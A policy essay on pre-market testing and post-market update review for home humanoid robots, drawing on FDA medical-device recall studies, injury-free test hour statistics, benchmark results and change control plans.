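Recall records also leave out the harm of making people wait. Grennan and Town (2020) included that harm in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, a study of heart stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. According to Penn LDI, 109 stents were on the market in Europe over the study period, compared with 21 in the United States. But only about 20 percent of the European stents had undergone a published clinical trial, compared with about 85 percent of the American ones.

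Grennan and Town built an economic model that weighed earlier access to more products against better information about their quality. They couldn't distinguish the US level of testing from the best level in their model, and they found that Europe could benefit from more testing. In an article for the LSE, they estimated that the best length for premarket trials was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European requirement. They also warned against extrapolating from their results on stents, and that warning applies even more to a general-purpose robot.

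The European Union has since raised its clinical requirements but may now lower them. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that proposed changes would let makers of high-risk devices rely more on data from similar products. Hwang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that proposal, although they come from the older European system.

### Device types that FDA moved to a lighter class

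Rogers compared how serious adverse events changed over the same years in device types that FDA deregulated and in types it did not. Because the comparison is between changes, it is unaffected by constant differences in risk, such as a pacemaker always being riskier than ventilator tubing. The method still works only if the two sets of devices would probably have followed similar trends without deregulation. Rogers found no sign that their trends diverged beforehand.

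Moves from Class III to Class II are the most relevant to a regulator choosing between PMA and clearance for a robot. Daily-wear soft contact lenses made this move, for example. Rogers could use only 12 such moves that FDA made on its own initiative. Before the change, these device types averaged 0.25 reports of hospitalisation a year each. After it, in the preferred comparison, each type had about three more reports a year than expected, a statistically significant increase. Two other comparison groups gave increases of about the same size, but with too much uncertainty to rule out chance.

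Rogers fairly describes the overall result as no consistent, significant change in adverse events. The statement in the paper's abstract that severe adverse events did not increase is a little too reassuring for these 12 types.

The increase may not mean that individual devices became less safe. New device submissions also rose by about three a year per type, from a base of about one, so there were probably more devices in use. Rogers could match only 3 of the 12 types to records of medical procedures, too few to work out a rate of harm per use. This finding matters most for robots, but it is one of the hardest to interpret because nobody has a good measure of how much the devices were used.

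The results are clearer for moves from Class II to Class I, which usually removed the need for clearance. Reports of hospitalisation were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers would have expected without the move. These device types had averaged only 0.14 such reports a year beforehand, so most of the effect must be an avoided increase rather than a fall. For the 15 types that Rogers could match to procedure records, the number of reports per procedure also improved.

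### The role of lawsuits

Removing a safety review could make products safer, and Rogers's main explanation is litigation. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many makers a partial defence against injury claims. Once FDA stopped requiring clearance for a device type, its makers lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries themselves.

Two further results fit this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies than at small ones, which can escape big damages by going bankrupt. In 2015, FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had no such legal protection to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety. This second result is evidence against the idea that competition or innovation alone had made the earlier devices safer.

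The explanation also limits what robot regulators can learn from the study. Makers of general-purpose robots have never had an FDA clearance to use as a defence, so exempting them from review would not expose them to any new threat of lawsuits. A law that introduced premarket review could even reduce the existing threat if courts accepted a successful review as a defence. Congress could avoid that by stating in the law that passing the review does not block injury claims.

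Rogers also suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a financial reason to check their safety practices. That would suit a start-up selling cheap humanoids, if insurers had enough data to price the risk.

### How old a product should be before review gets lighter

Rogers also estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II raised the share of adverse-event reports that were serious if the type had existed for less than about 30 years, and lowered it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 63 years. More than 80 percent of current Class III device types have existed for more than 30 years.

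These thresholds are less exact than they look. When Rogers used the logarithm of the number of serious events instead of their share, the relationship with age was only marginally significant for the first kind of move (p = 0.076) and not significant for the second (p = 0.289). It would therefore be unwise to write a 30-year threshold into a robot law. But the estimates suggest that lighter review is riskier while people are still learning how a product fails, as they are with humanoids run by vision-language-action models.

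Manufacturers could also exploit the definition of age. Rogers dates a device type from its earliest clinical study, patent or FDA submission. A humanoid maker might cite decades-old patents for walking robots to claim that its product was mature. A regulator could prevent this by measuring age from the first robots that used the same kind of control software.

FDA also chose which device types to move, and generally chose ones it considered relatively safe. In 1998, one criterion for ending clearance was that no deaths had appeared in recent reports. Rogers's results therefore apply to types that FDA already had some reason to trust. A robot regulator could get better evidence about its own rules by relaxing them for some robot types a year or two before comparable ones, and recording hours of use in both groups from the start.

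### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

None of these studies separates out devices that use artificial intelligence, which might fail in different ways. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3 percent) had been recalled. Nearly all of the 950 came through 510(k), so the study can't compare clearance with PMA.

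The 60 devices had 182 recalls, and 79 of them (43.4 percent) came within 12 months of clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference could be due to the devices' age, because a device cleared in 2023 can only have had an early recall by 2024. Lee and colleagues' estimates for individual devices account for this. They estimate that 3.4 percent had a recall within one year and 8.2 percent within five, so about two fifths of the five-year risk still fell in the first year.

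Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether FDA cleared the device before 2020. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Large public companies may also sell more units and have better systems for finding faults, in which case their recalls would partly reflect diligence.

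*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8 percent) had been recalled. The median time to recall was 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for devices with one.

That difference mostly disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The adjustment may have gone too far, because it included problems reported after sale, some of which poor testing could have caused. Even so, the evidence that clinical validation prevents recalls of AI devices is weaker than Lee and colleagues' figure suggests.

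Of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware, 29 had a recall (12.1 percent), compared with 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1 percent). After adjustment, the combined devices had 4.45 times the hazard of recall (interval 1.92 to 10.66). A humanoid robot belongs with the combined devices because a fault in its battery, motors or sensors can cause a recall even when its model works correctly.

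Ren and colleagues also found that devices with reported problems in how people used them were recalled more often. Of the 31 such devices, 12 had a recall. The adjusted estimate is very uncertain, but the concern applies easily to home robots.

Most of these devices have little else in common with a humanoid. Of the 903, 692 were radiology devices, many of which analyse scans without touching anyone. In Lee and colleagues' data, 109 of the 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors and only 14 were for physical hazards. The two studies give good reason to watch a new AI product closely in its first year or two, but they contain very little evidence about learned models that move heavy limbs near people.

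Ren and colleagues' introduction also shows that confusion over recall shares persists. They cite Dubin and colleagues as finding that most recalls involve 510(k) devices, then raise the possibility that faster routes lead to more problems. They don't mention that the same paper found a higher recall rate for PMA devices.

### What recalls measure and what they miss

A recall happens when someone, usually the maker, finds a problem and decides to act on it. The number of recalls therefore depends on how safe the products are, how well people look for faults, and how willing companies are to admit them.

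Some serious harms never lead to a recall. Dubin and colleagues give the example of Essure, a permanent birth control implant, which Bayer withdrew from the market without a formal recall despite widespread safety concerns. Laparoscopic morcellators, which cut up tissue inside the body, could spread cancerous cells. FDA responded with warnings and guidance, but nobody issued a recall.

The recall class isn't a reliable measure of total harm either, because it reflects how likely serious harm is and how bad it could be, not how many people have already suffered it. The ASR hip's recall was Class II, but Dubin and colleagues judged that the hip did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, whose recall was Class I.

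Counting recalled devices also ignores how many units are in use. A fault in 50 robots and a fault in 50,000 each count as one recall. People are more likely to discover faults in a popular robot because more of them use it, so a maker with few customers could have no recalls even if its product is dangerous.

Software updates make recall records even harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not include updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. A humanoid maker could discover that its robot sometimes grips a child's arm too tightly, send a corrected model to every home overnight and describe it as a routine improvement. The robot would then appear safer in the recall statistics than a competing robot whose maker had honestly reported the same fault. To make the figures comparable, a robot law would have to define which safety fixes count as recalls and require makers to report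 how many robots each fix covered and how long those robots had been in use.

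## Setting the tests a robot must pass before sale

A new humanoid has no recall history, so a regulator has to judge it mainly on tests. One test is to let some robots work around people and see whether anyone gets hurt. That can expose a dangerous robot quickly, but proving a robot safe this way takes longer than most makers could wait.

### How many hours without an injury would be enough

Suppose a group of robots works for n hours in total and causes no serious injury. If the true rate is r injuries per hour and stays constant, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest rate still compatible with the record is therefore:

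r = 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a maker would need 3 million hours without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that its robot causes fewer than one per million hours. A hundred robots running day and night would take about 3.4 years to log those hours. A single serious injury during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years.

Test hours are useful only if someone is close enough to the robot to get hurt. If each of the hundred robots spent two hours a day beside people, it would take about 41 years to accumulate 3 million such hours. A target of one serious injury per million hours isn't especially strict. At that rate, a million robots that each spent 1,000 hours a year near people would seriously injure about 1,000 people a year.

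*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the death rate of driverless cars was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles might be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher, but only if the cars caused none.

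Ten years later, one company has driven nearly that far. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes but weaker evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers at the 2016 report's national rate would have had only two or three deaths over that distance. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped.

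Waymo collected these miles after launching its service, so its record supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody could gather such evidence in advance. A humanoid maker would also find such a record harder to compile, because a mile of driving is a fairly standard unit of exposure, whereas an hour of housework could mean folding towels or carrying boiling water.

Rejecting a bad system takes much less time than proving a good one safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. For robots, by the rule of three, 3,000 hours without an injury are enough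 to rule out a rate of one injury per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. A hundred robots running at the same time could complete that trial in 30 hours. A regulator therefore has good reason to require a short trial, even though such a trial can't prove much about rare harm.

Test hours also provide more assurance when there is already good evidence that the design is safe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem pointed out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions first. Test driving should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

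Suppose a robot causes a serious injury, on average, either once every 10 million hours or once every 100,000 hours, and then works for 300,000 hours without causing one. An assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 95 percent sure that the robot is the safer kind. An assessor who started 90 percent sure should now be more than 99 percent sure, but that confidence is justified only if the engineering evidence supported starting at 90 percent. The researcher also warned that strong claims remain hard to prove by either method.

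### FDA's ideas for products with open-ended inputs

FDA has begun to consider how to test products that can receive almost any request. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, software that composes its answers instead of picking them from a fixed list. A reviewer cannot check every possible input to such a device, or to a general-purpose robot.

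FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. It says it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. It also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took several more years.

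FDA's approach is modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test doctors on a range of skills, rather than on every possible patient, then watch them practise under supervision. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) compares the benchmarking stage in FDA's paper to medical board exams and the clinical confirmation stage to supervised practice. In both stages, the maker would test the finished product in the form that customers will use, not the underlying model alone. For a humanoid, that means the complete machine, including its hands, battery and safety software.

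Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover. A maker would use the ones that suit its device. The table pairs each element with a possible test for a home robot.

| Element in FDA's paper | Possible test for a home robot |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Someone is lying on the kitchen floor. The robot should call for help, but not if the person is doing sit-ups |
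| Staying within scope | The owner asks for a forbidden task in several different ways. The robot should refuse, and still do the permitted ones |
| Handling uncertainty | A bottle has no label. The robot should ask before pouring from it |
| Knowledge and task fidelity | The robot reheats a meal without putting metal in the microwave |
| Gathering information | It checks whether a pan is hot before handing it to someone |
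| Measurement | It judges weight, distance and grip force correctly |
| Communication | People nearby can tell where it is about to move |
| Robustness and repeatability | It repeats a chore many times, with reworded requests and rearranged furniture |
| Performance across groups | It works as safely around children and wheelchair users, and understands different accents |
| Multi-step tasks | It notices a failed grip, and checks with the owner before throwing anything away |

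Over-caution is also a failure. A device that sends every patient to hospital does harm, and the owner of a robot that stops whenever a cat walks past will probably look for a way to disable the safeguard.

FDA also suggests that makers set the test methods and pass marks in advance, and that the judges, including any AI models used as judges, be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that outside organisations might run the benchmarks and manage the test data. Outside testing would suit robots, because few small makers could afford a realistic test house of their own.

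The paper is much vaguer about the pass marks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA doesn't discuss how makers should derive the requirements behind them, and that sample sizes remain an open problem. One option in the paper is to compare the device with a typical clinician. A robot that helps people out of the bath could similarly be required to do at least as well as a trained carer. But there is no obvious human standard for "helps around the house", because households tolerate very different amounts of breakage.

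None of the ten elements covers falling over or hitting someone. A robot regulator would have to add physical tests.

### From simulation to limited release

For the clinical confirmation stage, FDA describes five approaches in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. retrospective evaluation, on data from past patients
2. shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but staff don't see its output
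3. standardised patient interactions, with trained actors
4. adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the device handled real cases
5. a prospective study, which follows patients from the start

Not every device would need a prospective study. The robot equivalents below are listed in the same order, from tests that pose no risk to the public to tests that pose some risk.

**Simulation** takes the place of retrospective data in testing robots. Recordings from real homes are of limited use because a robot's first movement changes what its cameras would see next, which a recording can't show. A simulator can show this, and it can simulate thousands of kitchens overnight, including ones with a toddler in the way. But the result depends heavily on which tasks the tester simulates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4 percent on RLBench, a set of simulated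 manipulation tasks, and says that robots succeed in only 12 percent of real household tasks. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the 12 percent comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which is also a simulation, so both figures describe virtual robots and provide little evidence of how a metal hand feels on a real wrist.

Shadow deployment has a closer equivalent for robots, in which the model proposes movements in a real home while a human operator steers, and engineers can compare its proposals with the operator's movements. This is a safe way to find bad decisions, but it won't show what they would lead to, since the operator never carries them out.

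**Instrumented dummies** replace the actors in tests where a mistake could injure them. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of three service robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025. The testers drove a waist-high litter-collecting robot at 0.3 metres per second into devices that yield like human tissue and record the force. When a person steered the robot remotely, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable force, which a maker that tested only the autonomous mode would have missed.

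Standard test objects represent adults, so the team made its own versions of a five-year-old, one standing and one squatting, from cloth-covered cylinders and cones. The robot's camera detected most of the test objects but missed a thin chrome tube representing a barbecue leg. Dummies like these make tests repeatable, but they can't show what happens when a real five-year-old grabs the robot's arm and hangs on it.

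**Staged homes** let actors do some of that in rooms the tester can rearrange. The German tests suggest that a robot may do much worse outside a controlled setting. In a closed-off part of a station underpass, a cleaning robot removed all ten coffee spills. In a later test in the working underpass, coffee ended up spread across the floor. The setting may not fully explain the difference, because the project used two models from that manufacturer, the team did not record software versions, and each test had only one cleaning run.

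In **supervised pilots**, the robot works in real homes with someone ready to stop it. Independent reviewers can judge recordings of what it did, as clinicians would in FDA's fourth approach. Each time the supervisor steps in, the reviewers have to work out whether the robot would otherwise have hurt anyone, as developers of driverless cars do when they analyse test drives. Supervision also changes how people behave. In the underpass, many pedestrians kept their distance, partly because of markings around the robot's work area.

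A pilot needs a count of successes that doesn't rely on the robot's log. In a Munich park, researchers put out 23 pieces of litter, and the robot missed seven. Its log for the same run recorded 219 items collected. Most were cigarette butts already in the grass, but the software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts. A regulator with only the log would know roughly how busy the robot was, but not how much litter it had missed.

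**Limited release** means selling a fixed number of robots and tracking every one, much like a prospective study. If 1,000 robots each spent two hours a day near people, a year without a serious injury would rule out rates above about one in 240,000 hours. That is useful, but the limit is still about four times higher than one per million hours. The first buyers may also be unusually careful, and they and their visitors face the risk before anyone else does.

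### Success rates in 2026

Published tests from 2026 mostly measure whether a robot completes a task, and the figures are improving quickly in some areas. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a system that plans its actions and corrects its failures completed 49 percent of simulated household tasks that required it to move around, compared with 4 percent for a widely used vision-language-action model. On a real robot, the system succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent.

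General-purpose AI models can also control robots directly. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation assignments and Anthropic's Fable in 45, although nine of Fable's records were missing and counted as failures. In five episodes of a separate test of sitting down, Astra got within 20 centimetres of the target and tried to sit but failed each time, which could well make a real humanoid fall.

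*ManipScope* (2026) tests how well twelve robot models follow instructions. The best score fell from 67 percent at the easiest level to 44 percent at the middle level and 26 percent at the hardest. A different model came top at each level, so a robot's score on simple instructions is a poor guide to how it will rank on difficult ones.

Performance also varies a great deal between tasks that people would consider similar. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested a robot-control program on simulated layouts that its developers had not used when selecting it. After improvement, the program poured liquid into a cup in every trial and stacked bowls in 86 percent, but it made toast in only 29 percent and never stored a laptop and headphones. This is a problem for FDA's comparison with doctors, because an examiner who sees a person pour a drink and stack bowls can safely assume that the person can put away a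 laptop, but would have to test a robot on that task separately.

Testing several makers' robots may not reveal every weakness either. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task, and models with quite different designs tended to fail in the same ways. Success fell below 20 percent when the object they needed was hidden or covered. If competing robots share a weakness, showing that one does no worse than another offers little reassurance.

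These figures don't give an injury rate, because they count an annoying failure, such as standing still, the same as a dangerous one, such as dropping a pan. But they do suggest that a regulator should doubt any claim that a robot can already do whatever its owner asks.

### Testing for particular hazards

A regulator can tie tests more closely to injuries by starting with the ways a robot could cause them. The table lists suggested tests for four hazards of a home humanoid, which would be done in addition to certifying its emergency stop.

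| Hazard | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Drive the robot and swing its arms into measuring devices at top speed, in every operating mode | Peak force and pressure on each part of the body, with lower limits for children |
| Falls | Push the robot, wet the floor, run down the battery and cut the power, including on stairs | How often it falls, in which direction, and how hard it hits a dummy |
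| Pinching | Put instrumented fingers in its joints and grip, and between its body and a cupboard door | Clamping force, and whether someone could get free after a power cut |
| Misunderstood commands | Give vague, contradictory and misheard requests, including from a child or a television | The worst thing the robot did, as well as how often it was right |

Falls deserve more attention than they get with most machines. If a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it releases about 410 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from just over four metres. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but that might be enough to injure a small child. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, describes a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard focuses on how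 well the robots perform there, so a safety regulator would still have to set limits for what happens when they fail.

Existing limits for contact force are a starting point, but they mostly come from industry. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards are designed for healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. They also describe indirect hazards that a collision test would miss, such as a litter robot that picks up someone's medical supplies or knocks over a lit barbecue.

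In their own project, the litter and underpass robots passed their emergency-stop tests, and the underpass robot stopped at the edge of a staircase, but the team struggled to decide what to test beyond obstacles and stairs. The team ran no safety tests in the final, public phase because, it said, the robots had not changed, yet the paper says elsewhere that developers worked on them continuously. A regulator should require every test report to state the exact software version, so that it is clear which version of the robot passed.

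*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social effects. Misunderstood commands fall between these fields and may need the most new work.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Test reports alone don't show why a robot is safe enough to sell. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and other hazardous industries often ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

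The maker of a humanoid robot might claim that it will not seriously burn a child. The maker would divide this into smaller claims: the robot recognises hot pans, keeps away from children while carrying one, and can put it down if something goes wrong. Each would need its own evidence, such as tests with a heated pan and a child-sized dummy. The maker would also have to state its assumptions, perhaps that the kitchen is well lit. If the tests showed that the robot drops the pan when its battery fails, they would disprove the third claim. The maker could then fix the fault or remove carrying hot pans from the robot's intended uses.

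In 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would want in such a case for robots that inspect places like railways and nuclear sites. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that their list included a systematic analysis of hazards, evidence about both normal and backup modes, measures against foreseeable misuse, and testing in controlled places before wider use. The evidence should also be proportionate to the complexity of what the robot does.

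They also wanted proof that the safety system is independent of the AI. That will be difficult for a humanoid that needs its balance software to stop safely.

Safety cases suit general-purpose robots better than a fixed checklist does, because the maker has to argue from its own robot's abilities and uses. But the maker naturally looks for evidence that supports its case, so the regulator should pay independent assessors to look for evidence against it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) acknowledges that no training process will cover everything a robot may encounter, so the assessors could begin with situations that the maker left out. For the same reason, a good case should explain what the robot does when it doesn't recognise the situation.

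### When makers train for the test

Any published test gives makers a reason to prepare for it specifically. According to Innolitics, FDA's paper recognises three problems with public benchmarks: test material can leak into the training data, scores can rise until they no longer separate good products from bad, and the questions may not represent real use. A robot maker could go further and build a copy of the official test kitchen.

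*X2Real* (2026) tested four robot models in simulated conditions like those in training, then in unfamiliar ones. All four did worse overall in the unfamiliar conditions, and the developers' own model fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent. If a maker reported only the first figure, the figure would be accurate, but buyers and reviewers could overestimate how well the robot handles unfamiliar conditions.

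The usual remedy is to keep part of the test secret. A regulator could publish the hazards, methods and pass marks, but change the rooms, objects and wording each time. It could also buy the robots from a shop, so that the maker can't send a specially prepared one. Makers may fairly complain that they can't check their robots against a test they haven't seen. If a robot fails, its maker should at least get the recordings of the test.

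Hidden tests aren't much use unless the tasks are hidden as well as the scenes. The system in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* scored 49 percent on hidden scenes and 47 percent on the ones its developers had worked with, which is good evidence that they hadn't merely tuned it to particular rooms. But the hidden scenes involved the same chores, so the result is little guide to how the system would do on a chore that nobody had practised.

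### Rare harm behind a good average

Suppose two robots each complete 99 percent of 10,000 chores. One drops a sock 100 times. The other drops a sock 99 times and a pan of boiling water once. Their scores are identical, but the second robot is more dangerous, especially to a family with a small child. Researchers have started to measure this difference. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for the gap between success and safety. A regulator should likewise set a separate limit for each serious hazard, so that success at other chores can't offset burning someone.

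Separate limits can also avoid the need for 3 million hours of testing. Suppose that in ordinary use a child reaches for the robot's moving hand once every 1,000 hours. A laboratory can stage this 3,000 times with a dummy instead of waiting for it to happen. If the dummy never suffers a serious injury, the rule of three puts the risk below one in 1,000 such encounters. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that means less than one serious injury per million hours from this hazard. The test would take 100 hours at two minutes a trial.

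Testing with staged encounters works only for hazards that somebody has thought of, and only if the staged encounters resemble real ones. It also requires knowing how often the real encounters happen. If children actually reach for the robot's hand once every 100 hours, the same perfect test result would be compatible with ten serious injuries per million hours.

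## Reviewing updates to a robot already on the market

A humanoid's test results describe the version that was tested. If its maker retrains the model every month, version 40 will reach homes a little over three years after version 1, and the two may share little except their hardware.

Small losses can add up across updates. Suppose the maker compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a success rate up to half a percentage point lower. After 39 updates, version 40's success rate could be 19.5 points lower than that of the version the regulator reviewed, even though every update passed.

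Each update also partly resets the safety record. If 1,000 robots each spend two hours a day near people, a month without a serious injury rules out only rates above about one per 20,000 hours. The maker could add the hours from earlier versions, but that would assume the updates hadn't changed the risk, and the regulator is trying to find out whether they have.

Fully reviewing every update would take far too long. A 510(k) decision has recently taken 141 days on average, so 39 clearances one after another would take about 15 years. Device law therefore sorts changes by how much they could affect safety.

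### Which changes need a new review

The maker of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the maker keeps a written record of its reasoning, which Innolitics says is commonly called a "letter to file". FDA doesn't approve the letter in advance, but National Law Review warns that a maker can face consequences if the agency later challenges its decision. The maker therefore makes the first decision about whether its change needs a new 510(k), and it can avoid a fee and several months' delay by deciding that it doesn't.

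The FDA tried to revise its advice on these decisions in 2011. Manufacturers objected that they would have to file far more 510(k)s, and Congress made the agency withdraw the new guidance in 2012, according to Sidley (2017). Robot makers, who update their products much more often, would probably object at least as strongly.

The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval. With some exceptions, the maker needs a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) counted 10,776 supplements for 373 devices that FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. The table gives the share of each type of supplement and a robot change that might correspond to it.

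| Type of supplement | Typical change | Share | Possible robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New uses and some major design changes | 1.2% | Helping people out of the bath |
| 180-day | Major design changes and some label changes | 16.7% | A new hand |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 11.5% | A different touch sensor |
| Special | Label changes that improve safety | 3.3% | A new warning about stairs |
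| 30-day notice or 135-day | Manufacturing changes | 67.3% | A new way to weld the leg joints |

Only panel-track supplements require clinical data. Real-time supplements can cover minor software changes, and a robot maker might try to submit a retrained model this way because the surrounding code had barely changed. A regulator should instead classify the update by how much it could change the robot's behaviour.

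### Recalls after modifications

Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of any recall (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 44 percent). For Class I recalls, the increase was 32 percent (6 to 64 percent).

Medtech Insight's *Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications* reported that modified devices were about 30 percent more likely to have a recall than unmodified ones, a comparison the study didn't make. The study estimated a 28 percent increase in recall risk for one supplement more than the typical 2.5 a year. Because its model used the square root of the number of supplements, multiplying 28 percent by 39 updates would be meaningless.

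The study doesn't prove that the modifications caused the recalls. Doctors may use some devices more than others, which gives makers more reason to improve them and faults more chances to appear. A maker may also file supplements because it already knows about a problem. But in at least one case the link is fairly direct. In 2010 FDA approved a design change to the HeartMate II heart pump's bend relief, which protects a tube from kinking. Two years later the pump had a Class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. Dubin and colleagues attribute the recall to the design change, but FDA's recall database doesn't connect the two.

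The type of supplement may also matter. Makers used the real-time route for 61 percent of design changes, which implies that they and FDA considered most of those changes minor. Yet device design was the most common cause of recalls, behind 29 percent of all recalls and 23 of the 43 Class I recalls. After adjustment, the number of panel-track supplements had no clear association with recalls. Dubin and colleagues suggest that the clinical data in these supplements may have offered some protection, but the study included only 132 of them and could have missed an association.

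The Riata lead, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, shows how much can depend on a change that looks minor. St. Jude Medical brought Riata to market through a real-time supplement to an approval from the mid-1990s, then recalled it in 2011 because the leads failed too often. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead also reached the market through a supplement and was later recalled. Hundreds of thousands of patients worldwide had received one of these leads, and Dubin and colleagues say that both were linked to multiple deaths.

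Riata had 78 supplements between 1996 and 2012, according to a commentary by Hope Caughron and Sanket Dhruva reported in Medtech Insight. Some may have come after the recall, so the number doesn't show how many changes led to the failure. Caughron and Dhruva proposed limiting how many supplements a device can have without new clinical safety data. A similar limit would suit robots. A regulator could require a new trial in homes after a certain number of updates, or sooner if the robot's behaviour has changed substantially.

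### Adding AI to a surgical navigation system

Acclarent's TruDi Navigation System shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The company, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the device in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries during the device's first three years or so on the market and at least 100 since the change, or roughly nine times as many a year.

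According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous the device became. Nobody has confirmed the reports, and FDA can receive several about the same event. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations before and after the change. If surgeons used the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would have stayed the same. News of the strokes or the lawsuits could also have encouraged people to report problems.

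An investigator would need to know how many operations used each version, and whether the AI feature was on when something went wrong. A robot regulator could require makers to start recording both before they release a major update, to provide a baseline.

### The three parts of a change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorise certain changes to a device before the maker has made them. The maker submits the plan with the device and, if FDA authorises both, can make the listed changes without another submission. The first plans date from as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 2022. FDA published guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

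A plan starts with a description of the permitted changes. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's intended use. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will get the same ones.

The next part, the modification protocol, is the maker's procedure for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and delivering the update. The developers should have no access to the test data. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the one before it, which would expose a slow decline over 39 updates. If the software controls hardware, the tests have to cover the hardware too. If a version misses its pass mark and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must not release that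 change.

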